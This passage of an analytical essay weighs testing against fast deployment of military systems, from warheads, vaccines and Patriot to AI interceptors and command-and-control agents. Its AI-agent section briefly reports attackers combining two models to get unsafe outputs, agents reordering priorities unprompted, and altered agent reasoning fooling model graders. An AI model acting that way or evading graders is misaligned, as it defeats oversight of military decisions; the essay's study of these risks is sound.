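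Thirty trials would have about a nine in ten chance of catching a flaw that appears in 8 per cent of engagements, but only about a one in four chance of catching one that appears in 1 per cent. At the lower detection rate, the one-month trial in the example would save 79 lives, fewer than fielding the system now. A force that has time for only 30 trials and mainly fears rare flaws should run them in the conditions most likely to cause trouble, or field the system without delay.

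These figures also hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real engagements. Thirty flights over the same desert in the same week are weaker evidence than thirty flights in different places and seasons.

As in the helicopter example, attackers can also exploit a weakness once they find it, and even 300 trials may not reveal it first. Suppose an interceptor always misses drones that approach out of a low sun, and such approaches occur in one ordinary engagement in 1,000. About three-quarters of the time, 300 randomly chosen trials would not include a single one. Once the attackers notice the weakness, they can send every drone in at sunset, and the failure rate in those raids will rise from 0.1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The average failure rate estimated from random trials can therefore be far too low when attackers seek out the conditions in which a system does worst.

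Testers can have a team play the attacker and search for failures. This usually finds more faults per trial, but it does not produce a failure rate, and real attackers have more time to search than the team does.

### Nuclear warheads

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of relying on few tests. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) states that American laboratories usually conducted fewer than ten nuclear tests of a warhead design during its development and service life. Even if ten tests all succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The laboratories therefore also relied on component tests, safety margins and the judgement of experienced designers.

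One-third of the nuclear weapon designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 needed further nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, though experts had considered each of them adequately tested when it entered service. In three-quarters of those cases, nuclear testing also revealed the problem. Miller and his co-authors worked for the Livermore laboratory, which designed warheads, and were arguing against tighter limits on tests, so they had an interest in stressing such failures. But they also wrote that there is "no such thing" as a thoroughly tested weapon, an awkward admission for a weapons laboratory.

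During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, when the United States conducted no nuclear tests, scientists reviewed their safety data and realised that the tests of one new bomb, the B28, had not covered the worst case. They had run many tests to check that an accidental detonation at one point in a warhead's conventional explosive would not cause a nuclear explosion. The Air Force suspended some bomber missions in Europe at a time of high tension. The scientists could switch production to a safer design only because they had data from an earlier test.

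The designers of the W47, the warhead on the first Polaris submarine missiles, could not finish testing its safety before the moratorium began, so they added a mechanical safeguard. They filled the hollow core with neutron-absorbing wire, which would prevent a nuclear explosion until a motor pulled it out during arming. The wire became brittle in storage, and it could break or jam and leave the warhead a dud. Published estimates of the share of warheads that would have failed at the worst point range from half to three-quarters. The United States had to rebuild or replace them during the 1960s.

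The wire was a compensating safeguard that probably made accidents less likely, but nobody had established how years in a submarine would affect it. A no-fire corridor for an interceptor needs its own tests for the same reason. For example, if the software loses track of its position when the enemy jams satellite navigation, it may stop firing altogether or fire in the wrong place.

### Emergency use of medicines

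American medicines law has a formal lower standard for emergencies. To approve a drug, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled trials. Under a 2004 law, it can issue an emergency use authorisation for an unapproved product, or for a new use of an approved one, once the health secretary has declared that an emergency or the significant potential for one justifies it. The FDA must then find that:

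- the disease or other threat is serious or life-threatening;
- it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective";
- its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks;
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

These findings resemble the premises of compelled deployment. The FDA must still consider all the available evidence, but it can act on much less than ordinary approval requires. As far as practicable, recipients must be told that the authorisation is for an emergency, what the risks are and that they can refuse. Manufacturers generally have to monitor and report harmful effects. The authorisation lapses when the emergency declaration ends, and the FDA can revoke it sooner. In June 2020 it revoked its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 after eleven weeks, because new evidence suggested that the drug was unlikely to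 work.

The first authorisation was for the US military. From 1998 the Pentagon required many troops to take an anthrax vaccine. Some of them sued, arguing that its licence did not cover inhaled anthrax, the form they would face in an attack. In October 2004 a federal judge halted compulsory vaccination because the FDA had not followed the proper procedure in deciding that the licence covered inhaled anthrax. The Pentagon then determined that there was significant potential for a military emergency involving anthrax, and the FDA authorised the vaccine in January 2005.

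Troops could refuse the vaccine without punishment. The law lets the president waive that right for the armed forces on national security grounds, but President George W. Bush did not. Pentagon officials later said that about half of those offered the vaccine had declined it. The FDA completed its full review in December 2005 and found the vaccine safe and effective. The authorisation expired the next month. In October 2006 the Pentagon announced that it would make vaccination compulsory again for many troops.

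The timing suggests that the court's ruling created the urgency as much as any new threat did. But the Pentagon could not lower the standard alone, because an outside agency had to judge the evidence. The troops also gained a choice.

The FDA can also ask for more evidence when more people are at risk. In 2020 it wanted large trials of COVID-19 vaccines, with at least two months of follow-up for half of the participants, before authorising them. Millions of healthy people would receive the vaccines, so even a rare side effect could have harmed many of them.

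A similar process for military AI could require an independent tester to find that a system may be effective, tell its operators about known faults, collect reports of failures and set an end date. The right to refuse is harder to transfer, because an operator could decline to rely on a targeting program but the people living near the target could not. That is a reason to demand stronger evidence for weapons than for tools that mainly endanger their own users.

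### Testing AI agents for command and control

So far the systems under test have been fairly fixed, such as a warhead or a vaccine. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, using other software and keeping a record of what happened. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" in June 2026 when it announced Agent Network, a set of agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options.

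Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether current testing methods can support that kind of promise. Command and control is the work of directing forces, from setting goals to adjusting plans. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices and concluded that each holds less well for AI agents.

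| Testers usually assume that | An agent may |
|---|---|
| they can sort its behaviour into classes and sample each class | combine its tools into actions that nobody listed |
| they can specify its inputs in advance | choose its own sources while it works |
| it connects to a known set of other systems | gain new tools and partners after approval |
| repeated trials are comparable | take a different path after one small early variation |
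| evidence stays valid until somebody changes the system | behave differently because of what it remembers |
| its objective stays the same | reorder its priorities without instructions |
| parts behave the same way together as they do apart | pass errors or contradictions to other agents |
| an operator can supervise it | work faster than the operator can follow |

In one of the paper's five scenarios, an agent recommends which units to move. One recommendation sends a maintenance unit to another support area. Another removes the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester might group both as "unit reassignments", test only one, and conclude that the agent handles the group well.

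In another scenario, an agent tracks the ships around a naval force. When one officer takes over from another, the agent passes on its own guesses mixed with sensor detections, and the new officer can't tell which are which. The guesses also stay in the agent's memory and affect its later behaviour. No rule requires a new test, because the software version is still the one the testers approved. Wiping the memory would restore the tested condition, but the agent would lose the continuity that makes it useful.

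Testing the parts separately can also mislead. A planning agent may hand supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents, and each may return a plan that is sound on its own but assumes a different timetable from the others. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, attackers obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two AI models, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. The attackers chose the combination deliberately, so a military system would not necessarily do as badly.

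The paper's main conclusion is that testers can't currently support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control", but may be able to support narrower ones, of which it proposes ten. Three define the job: the agent works within a stated role and setting, testers can recognise a dangerous plan even if the final answer looks acceptable, and software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before they happen. Three are about change over time: testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from normal variation, trace its cause, and make a correction reach everything the agent remembers. The other four are about groups of agents: testers should measure the whole group's performance, observe its internal messages, trace how errors spread, and detect behaviour that appears only when the agents work together.

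Some of the methods are straightforward. Testers can measure normal variation by running the same task many times from the same starting memory. They can detect later changes by keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent, feeding it a sample of the live inputs and comparing its answers with those of the agent in service. Other methods are less reliable. Language models can grade long records of an agent's work, but in one study, altering the agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

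Because an agent changes in use, the authors would keep the decision to field it under review. They would specify when evidence expires and make a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Adding an agent to a group, for example, would reopen approval of the whole group. This suits a commander under pressure better than a single long test, because a narrow claim takes less time to support and later evidence can widen it. But it also creates work during the fighting, when testers and computing power may be scarce, and nobody yet knows how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new review.

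The authors inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, and did not test a military agent. They used public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. They did not fully assess human supervision, which requires different research methods. The paper is therefore strong evidence that the public case for trusting these agents has gaps, but weak evidence about how often the agents will fail.

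### Readiness levels for AI

Defence officials already have a common scale for a technology's maturity. Technology readiness levels run from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI. An AI model might reach level 7, with a prototype demonstrated in an operational setting, and still fail when enemy action or the weather creates conditions unlike those in its training data.

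Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, propose five criteria to use as gates before deployment:

- *Alignment*: the system stays within the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement.
- *Justified confidence*: tests, including stress tests, support the belief that it will work.
- *Governance*: named people monitor it, control changes and can shut it down.
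- *Data readiness*: its training and test data resemble the conditions it will meet.
- *Human readiness*: its users understand its limits and have practised with it.

If a drone learned to recognise vehicles only from summer images, evaluators would record low data readiness for winter operations. The force could then collect winter images or avoid using the drone in snow. An independent team would do the assessment, because developers tend to be optimistic. A logistics program would get a lighter review than an autonomous weapon.

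Under the proposal, a force with an urgent need might deploy a system that only partly meets one criterion, as long as it records the shortfall and takes steps to reduce the danger. In other cases, a low score for alignment or confidence should stop deployment until somebody corrects the fault. This distinction is sensible because a force can train more operators while a system is in use, but cannot easily limit the damage from a weapon that pursues the wrong targets.

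Browne and Bailey do not define numbered levels for each criterion or say what score is enough. They suggest that a system with a 10 per cent rate of invented answers would not be ready, but the acceptable rate depends on the job and on what the force would use instead. They argue that the framework is feasible but report no trial of it. They wrote about narrow AI systems that perform one task, so the framework would be even harder to apply to an agent that keeps changing.

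For now, the five criteria work better as a checklist than as a measurement. The commander in the worked example could use them to identify where a flaw might be, but not to determine whether its probability is 5 per cent or 50.

### Who does the testing

All these methods require testers, and Hegseth's cuts have left the Pentagon's independent test office with fewer. Hegseth wrote in his 27 May order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery.

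Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove an important independent check (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*). Both effects are plausible. GAO found that the remaining staff were overloaded, but also that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. In the worked example, cutting the trial from three months to one makes it worthwhile. But if the one-month trial caught only half of the flaws, it would be worth 82 lives, which is less than skipping the trial.

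The effect is clearest in programmes that use "middle tier" acquisition, a fast-track route for prototyping and fielding. In fiscal year 2024 the test office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of them. By February 2026, Military Times reports, its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. The auditors quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) warned of "undocumented shortfalls", faults that crews cannot allow for because nobody has recorded them. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes and of classified ones.

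Outsiders have also lost access to past results. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the office removed all public reports from its website. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation. Some secrecy is reasonable in wartime, because an enemy can use a published list of faults. But the office had for years published annual reports that left out classified details. Without them, outsiders have less evidence for judging whether faster fielding reduces safety.

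The Pentagon relies heavily on vendor-provided benchmarks to evaluate frontier models, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. Vendors know their models well and can test them quickly, which helps when the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days. But vendors also want to sell their models, and the tasks they choose may have little in common with military work. Results can vary greatly with the task. On one benchmark the paper cites, frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, depending on the model. The latest public comparison of human analysts with Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, dates from 2024.

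Congress has tried to build more capacity through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which provided for a sandbox where developers and soldiers could test AI, a committee to oversee the department's AI, and the team that was to develop a single framework for assessing models. By mid-August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed, and Kane and Chaudhry report that the department had established none of them. Staff in the department's Responsible AI office had begun to design clearer test processes that spring, but some then took buyouts or left because of an order to return to in-person work.

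Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres. Testers would compare models with human analysts on classified data, attack the models with deceptive inputs and repeat the tests for each new version. They would speed up security approval, which establishes whether software endangers the network it runs on, but would not relax the separate check that the software does its job. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, but the proposal would also help people who want AI deployed quickly, because commanders are more likely to use a system if they trust the test.

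### Test ranges built in peacetime

Testing can still be possible in war because much of the time it takes goes into preparation that a force can do before anyone attacks, such as building a range, collecting data, agreeing on measures and hiring people. In the worked example, a force without a range might need three months for its trial and would do better to skip it. If a range is ready and the trial takes one month, testing first is the best choice, and the value of the trial rises by 16 lives.

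Armed forces buy vehicles and aircraft over decades, but the software inside has to change within days or hours. *Software-Defined Defence* (2026), by Sofia, Mendez and colleagues at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, proposes doing much of the checking early, in simulation, and repeating it automatically as the software changes. Car makers and other civilian industries already use such methods. The goal is to establish tests against active opponents and jamming by 2027, and to try the whole process with real operators by 2030.

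They acknowledge that most of these methods are unproven under attack, and fortiss offers to supply some of the tools. A simulation can also leave out conditions that the designers overlooked. If nobody modelled low sun, a million simulated engagements will not reveal that the interceptor fails in it. Forces therefore need real trials to check the simulation, even if they run far fewer of them.

American practice does not yet match this. GAO found that the rules for major weapons also largely omit companies' use of digital twins, virtual copies of a product that engineers update with real data. According to Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, which would have had Navy programmes plan for continuing feedback from users. Some obstacles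 are mundane, such as the trouble Air Force officials working on a new training jet had getting test data promptly and transferring large files.

Skilled testers take longer to replace than equipment. Miller and colleagues estimated that the judgement of nuclear weapons experts could decay in as little as three to five years without tests. AI testers' judgement might decay sooner because the models change every few months. An office that dismisses its testers in a quiet year may not be able to rehire them when the raids begin.

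Preparation also lets testers respond when the enemy adapts. If the base had a working simulator and a crew to run it, the crew could load the flight paths from last night's raid and find out by the afternoon whether the interceptor would miss drones that flew the same paths.

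## Staged deployment when use cannot start small

Some faults appear only after weeks of use amid dust, tired crews and attackers who keep changing their methods. An organisation that starts small, as the hospital could with its tumour tool, limits the harm from these faults, learns about them and can still go back to how it worked before.

If every base in a region needs the interceptor this week, the force can't limit harm by starting with a few users. It still learns, probably faster, because 50 bases produce more engagements than one, but by then any fault has reached all of them. A base can switch the interceptor off and go back to its old guns only if it has stored them and still has trained gunners.

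### Limits other than numbers

A force that has to equip everybody at once can still start small in other ways. For the interceptor, the steps might look like this:

| Limit on | First step | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Fire only over empty ground inside the fence | Fire over nearby roads and villages |
| Target type | Small, slow drones | Faster drones, then cruise missiles |
| Degree of automation | Software aims and a person fires | Software fires and a person can stop it |
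| Authority to fire | A senior officer permits automatic fire, one raid at a time | The crew on duty decides |
| Duration of approval | Two weeks | Six months |

Suppose each of 50 bases is attacked by 100 drones a month. At each base, the old guns stop 20, the interceptor stops 60 if a person approves each shot, and it stops 70 if it fires automatically. Giving every base the interceptor with human approval immediately provides 80 per cent of the possible improvement. The force can then allow automatic fire at five bases. If automatic fire has a dangerous fault, it endangers people at those five, and the other 45 provide a comparison. This plan fails if people approve shots too slowly. If the interceptor stopped only 25 drones with human approval, every base would need automatic fire, and the force would have to rely on limits on where the interceptor fires and at what types of target.

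Armies already issue equipment in a similar way. The US Army normally gives new equipment a full release, which certifies that it is safe, suitable and supportable. If the equipment falls short, officials can grant a *conditional release* instead. They list the shortcomings, restrict use accordingly, and set out a plan for removing each condition. For example, the Army might issue a truck with weak brakes but limit its speed until the maker replaces the brakes.

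*Weapons control orders* apply the same idea to firing. "Weapons free" allows air defence crews to fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only at targets they have identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a formal order. A commander can change the order by radio in seconds and set different orders for different areas.

These orders assume that a gunner can recognise an aircraft. In the interceptor, software does this, and nobody has properly tested its ability to do so. "Weapons tight" would restrict the interceptor very little, because a program that mistakes a helicopter for a drone will report that it has identified a drone. The commander needs a check that does not depend on the software's classification, such as the target's position or a coded reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder.

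### The proximity fuze

In the Second World War, the Allies deployed the proximity fuze in stages, by location. Older anti-aircraft shells burst at a time the crew set before firing, so a small timing error wasted the shell. The proximity fuze contained a tiny radio transmitter and set off the shell when the echo from a nearby aircraft became strong enough.

American scientists developed the proximity fuze in a hurry. According to NavWeaps, the goals that physicist Merle Tuve posted for the laboratory included "Shoot at an 80 percent job; we can't afford perfection." Carnegie Science reports that shells with the fuze shot down target drones over the Chesapeake Bay in August 1942. Five months later, the cruiser USS *Helena* brought down a Japanese bomber with five of these shells.

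An 80 per cent job on the proximity fuze leaves duds, and the enemy can learn how to build the fuze from a dud that falls on land. The British had learned to defeat German magnetic mines by taking one apart. According to WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo*, the Allies therefore allowed the fuze only over deep water at first. In 1944 British gunners also used it against V-1 flying bombs, mostly from the coast, where duds fell into the sea.

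Ground forces wanted the fuze too, because a shell that bursts just above the ground is far deadlier to troops in the open. The Pentagon refused, fearing that the Germans would copy the fuze and use it against Allied bombers, or learn to jam it. General Eisenhower protested and eventually won, according to the online encyclopedia Citizendium's *Proximity fuze*, and the artillery used the fuze in the Battle of the Bulge in December 1944. Kevin Allen writes that when the German offensive began on 16 December, Colonel George Axelson ordered the gunners to fire the new shells before Eisenhower had given permission. The exact date of first use on land is uncertain. In *Proximity fuze use prior to the Bulge*, Ross (2013) recalls seeing it several weeks earlier.

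Restricting the fuze to deep water gave the Allies almost two years of combat use with little danger that the enemy would capture one. The limit was easy to obey because a ship's captain always knows whether the ship is over deep water. It was meant to keep the enemy from learning about the fuze, so it was less useful against ordinary malfunctions. It also meant that soldiers fought in Italy and France without the fuze, though nobody knows how many lives it would have saved there.

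Axelson's decision shows how such limits tend to end. The shells were already beside the guns, and only an order prevented their use. A force that wants a limit to hold in an emergency should either keep the stock elsewhere or build the limit into the equipment, as with the interceptor's no-fire corridor.

Secrecy also kept evidence from the Allies' own commanders. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, closely guarded a discovery that the fuze was easy to defeat. According to WW2DB, Bush believed the armed forces would never use the fuze if they knew. His decision worked out, but commanders had to choose where to use the fuze without knowing its main weakness.

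### Predator

The Predator, an American reconnaissance drone, went to war years before its formal operational test. It began as a technology demonstration in 1994 and flew over Bosnia in 1995, then over Kosovo and Iraq. In October 2000, testers ran the operational test on a production-standard system of four aircraft.

The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, judged the Predator "not operationally effective or suitable" in its *Annual Report FY2001* (2002). The aircraft's errors in locating targets were about twice the permitted size. The Air Force wanted at least one aircraft over a distant area for 75 per cent of the time, but the testers estimated that it could manage 60 per cent at best. The Predator needed preventive maintenance about every 19 hours, although a normal flight was supposed to last at least 20. It also could not fly safely through icing clouds, because a commander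 had barred the new de-icing wings from the test after engineers found a danger in them.

The office reported to Congress in September 2001. Within weeks Predators were flying over Afghanistan, where they sent live video to gunships and occasionally fired missiles. *The Little Predator That Could* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002) quotes an Air Force general who called the verdict "very interesting, because it's working well with us".

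Both judgements can be right, because the testers measured the Predator against everything the Air Force had asked for, including long distances and bad weather, while commanders gave it jobs it could do. DOT&E attributed most of the difference to this, writing that units used it "well within known limitations", and added that operators had invented workarounds, often cumbersome. In effect, the Air Force had staged the Predator's deployment by task, though without a written plan.

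The test still predicted real losses. At least three Predators crashed in the Afghan campaign by early 2002, two of them because ice formed on the wings in cloud. The Air Force had lost about 20 Predators since the programme began, mostly over enemy territory. It could tolerate these losses because nobody was on board and each aircraft cost about $2.5 million.

Years of operation also did not get the problems fixed. Assessments between 1995 and 2000 identified major shortcomings, and many of them reappeared in the October 2000 test. By then the Air Force had already bought all 12 planned systems. Somebody must have the money and authority to act on the lessons of early use before the orders are complete.

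The larger successor to the Predator, the MQ-9, also entered service before any dedicated operational test, as DOT&E later noted. In its March 2009 report, DOT&E judged each of the aircraft's roles separately. It found the MQ-9 effective at attacking targets but could not judge how well the aircraft found them, because engineers had not finished integrating its radar. With separate findings like these, a commander could use the aircraft to attack targets that others had located while testing of its own search continued. DOT&E also warned that nobody had tested the aircraft's computer security, so its weaknesses in that area were unknown.

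### Mine-resistant vehicles

The Humvees already in use in Iraq protected their crews poorly against roadside bombs, even with added armour. Marine commanders asked for a better vehicle in February 2005 and eventually got the MRAP, a heavy truck with a raised, V-shaped hull that deflects a blast away from the people inside.

GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) describes how the Pentagon combined testing with mass production. In early 2007 the Marine Corps gave contracts to nine companies and ordered four vehicles from each. One company could not deliver in time, and another's vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements. The Marines began testing the rest in March 2007 and placed larger orders as the results came in. The early tests concentrated on whether the crew would survive an explosion. Later tests covered bigger bombs, radio equipment and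 12,000 miles of driving per vehicle.

Production expanded before testing was complete. Companies delivered 64 vehicles in May 2007 and 1,189 in December. The Marine Corps had ordered thousands before the operational tests began and thousands more before they ended. By May 2008, a month before testing finished, the companies had delivered 9,121 vehicles, none of which would have been available to a force that waited for the full results.

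The tests found faults in every company's vehicles, affecting reliability, handling and safety. Some faults required changes to vehicles already in service. The government also decided not to field about 110 vehicles it had bought from two companies, less than 1 per cent of the 14,173 it had ordered by mid-2008. GAO's Michael Sullivan (2009), in *Defense Acquisitions*, called the overall results very good. Army evaluators rated all the vehicles survivable, but effective and suitable only "with limitations". Soldiers liked them for convoys and for clearing bombs from roads, but found them poorly suited to patrols in narrow streets or long drives off the road.

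Pentagon officials put the casualty rate at 6 per cent for MRAPs, compared with 22 per cent for armoured Humvees and 15 per cent for the Abrams tank, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). The vehicles did different jobs and faced different bombs, so the figures exaggerate or understate the benefit of MRAPs by an unknown amount, though the gap between MRAPs and Humvees is large.

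Testing caused little of the delay. The first units were ready to use the vehicles 33 months after the Marines requested them, and 21 of those months passed before anybody placed an order. The Marine Corps had at first decided that armoured Humvees would be enough. Buying four vehicles earlier and blowing them up in tests would have cost very little and might have saved more lives than skipping every later test.

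Some of this success would be hard to repeat with AI. A steel hull that survives a blast on a test range will usually survive the same blast in Iraq, so testers can learn a lot about thousands of hulls from a few samples. But image recognition that works on a range may fail in a different landscape. The Pentagon also bought designs from five companies, which complicated repairs but meant that a fault in one design would leave the others usable. Interceptors from five companies would offer less of this protection if they all relied on the same AI model or training pictures.

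### Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that it also wounded 97 people. A Patriot anti-missile battery was on duty but did not fire.

The Army designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe, where each battery would move often and run only a few hours at a time. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place and ran for days. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains why the difference mattered. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile should appear next and examined only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time.

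Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by one-tenth, which has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals. The computer kept only 24 binary digits, which made each tick about 0.000000095 seconds too short. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travelling at 2,000 metres a second, the speed that fits GAO's figures, covers nearly 700 metres in that time.

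| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Israeli crews, who also used Patriot, had connected data recorders to their batteries. On 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials knew that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. The error grows steadily, at 2.5 per cent an hour, so it would reach that limit after 20 hours. Nobody at the office did this calculation. Officials there assumed that American crews did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch.

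They corrected the software and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, about five times the limit. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

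The crew could have removed the error without new software by switching the computer off and on, which reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. Doing this every eight hours would have put the battery out of operation for about 0.3 per cent of the time, and with six batteries around Dhahran, the crews could probably have taken turns. A limit on running time, sent by radio on 12 February, would have protected the barracks better than the best possible software repair that was still in transit.

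American commanders also had portable data recorders but chose not to connect them, because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. That worry was reasonable in the middle of a war, but without the recordings, the Army learned about its own weapon mainly from another country's crews.

Patriot ran ordinary software with an error that an engineer could find and explain. (Its shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003 had more to do with how people supervised it.) The Army also knew that it was using Patriot outside its original design, against faster targets and for much longer at a time. A rule requiring a new test after such a change would have led to an endurance test, which the Army ran only after the 1991 war.

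A fast update can spread a fault, as when the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective file to customers' computers all at once in July 2024. Patriot's crews also had to shut a battery down for one or two hours to install each new version, which they did six times during the conflict. A sensible compromise is to send the operating limit to everyone immediately, install the correction at a few batteries first, and install it at the rest a day or two later if the first few still work.

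### Ukraine's short cycle

Ukraine has shortened the process more than any other country at war. A drone maker normally asks the defence ministry to "codify" a model. The ministry checks the model's documents and test results, gives it a stock number and admits it to service, after which state agencies can buy it in quantity. The government simplified these steps after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Units can also order drones themselves through Brave1 Market, a state online shop that opened in 2025. Other drones reach the front as gifts or from brigade-run workshops, with little central testing.

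Much of the staging happens after approval. Makers send engineers to the front or exchange messages with crews, who tell them when a radio frequency has stopped working or a camera fails in the cold. The next batch may have a different radio. Software can change faster. Delta, the army's shared digital map, combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes how developers added features, including automated target recognition, while units were using it in combat, and delivered updates in days rather than months. Codifying a drone therefore provides little assurance about its software six months later.

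The high failure rates that Watling and Reynolds estimated for FPV drones cover all causes, including jamming and pilot error. There seem to be no public data on how often an update has made a drone worse or how often guidance software has steered a drone into the wrong object.

This approach suits cheap drones, as combat suited the Predator, because losing one is tolerable. If a bad update makes an FPV drone fly into a field, the unit loses a few hundred dollars and tries another. But an error in Delta's shared map can mislead many units at once. Quick feedback can also help the enemy if it leaks. Soldiers first coordinated through apps such as Telegram, which leaked information about their users, and in September 2024 the government banned Telegram on official devices.

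### Is combat the best test?

Officials and drone makers often argue, with some reason, that war tests equipment better than any test range. The Army learned how Patriot behaved against Scuds only when Iraq fired them, and no American range in 2021 had jamming like that on the Ukrainian front. Combat also involves exhausted operators and a clever enemy, which test plans tend to leave out.

But a test needs a record of what happened, and failures in combat often leave none. Suppose a unit flies 100 drones with new guidance software. Forty lose contact for good. Of the other 60, 45 hit their targets, and the maker announces a success rate of 75 per cent. The true rate could be anywhere from 45 per cent, if all the lost drones missed, to 85 per cent, if all of them hit. The test was also supposed to reveal faults in the software, but the maker cannot tell whether the lost drones suffered from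 such a fault, jamming or flat batteries.

Rewards can widen the gap. Ukrainian units earn points for hits they confirm on video and spend the points on more equipment. This gives good information about which drones succeed and directs money towards them, but a crew has little reason to spend an hour documenting a miss. Kreps argues that commanders cannot diagnose mistakes without reliable logs, and proposes that every AI recommendation include the time, model version and supporting evidence.

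Commanders also choose where to use a new system, as they did with the Predator, so its record reflects the easier jobs. The enemy adapts too, and a hit rate measured in March may be useless by June. In Iraq, insurgents answered armoured Humvees with larger bombs and with charges that could pierce heavy armour, so the previous year's casualty rates became less and less useful for predicting the next attack.

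Combat reveals unexpected problems better than any other test, but failure rates are hard to measure there. A force can learn more from combat use by fitting recorders, counting every launch and giving some units the old version for comparison. The comparison is harder to justify if the new version is clearly saving lives, but when nobody knows which version is better, the units with the old one are not obviously worse off.

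### Gradual fielding within set limits

In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, a report for the auditing company BABL AI and the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership, Davidovic and Regan argue that a government has a moral duty, even before fighting begins, to prepare in ways that make unjust killing less likely. They conclude that for AI weapons this requires rigorous testing, followed by gradual fielding within an *operating envelope*, the set of conditions in which people expect the weapon to behave as intended.

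Davidovic and Regan quote an earlier proposal to treat autonomous weapons like junior doctors, who may do more without supervision as they gain experience. A force would first certify only some of a weapon's abilities and continue testing the others. They also want written rules on which changes to the software or surroundings require a new test. The Patriot failure at Dhahran supports such rules, because the system was still operating under its old approval in completely different surroundings.

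Their proposal is stricter than most of the wartime practice described here. They would not deploy an AI weapon without rigorous testing, whereas the MRAP programme sent thousands of vehicles to war with the testing half done. A defender who has no choice but to deploy may be unable to test the whole weapon that rigorously, but could still test a small part of what it does, such as firing at slow drones over empty ground, and leave the rest switched off.

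Setting the envelope is harder. Davidovic and Regan acknowledge that a recognition program may work in one region and fail in another for reasons nobody anticipated, and that operators may not notice when a weapon has left familiar conditions. The limits that worked best in the historical cases were easy to measure, such as restricting the fuze to deep water. A limit on Patriot's running hours would have been just as easy to measure. An instruction to avoid "unusual lighting" would be much weaker, because the crew and the software may both misjudge the lighting. If testers suspect that the interceptor fails in low sun, the commander should give the crew a time of day and a compass direction in which a person must approve each shot.

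They also recommend *shadow testing*, in which a system decides what it would do but cannot act. All 50 bases could do this from the first night. A person would approve each shot while the software recorded when it would have fired by itself, and testers could count how often it would have targeted a helicopter. This would give the force much of the evidence it needs about automatic fire without the danger of using it. Shadow testing would not show how the attackers will respond, because they cannot adapt to a mode that has never fired at them.

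## Human review at wartime speed

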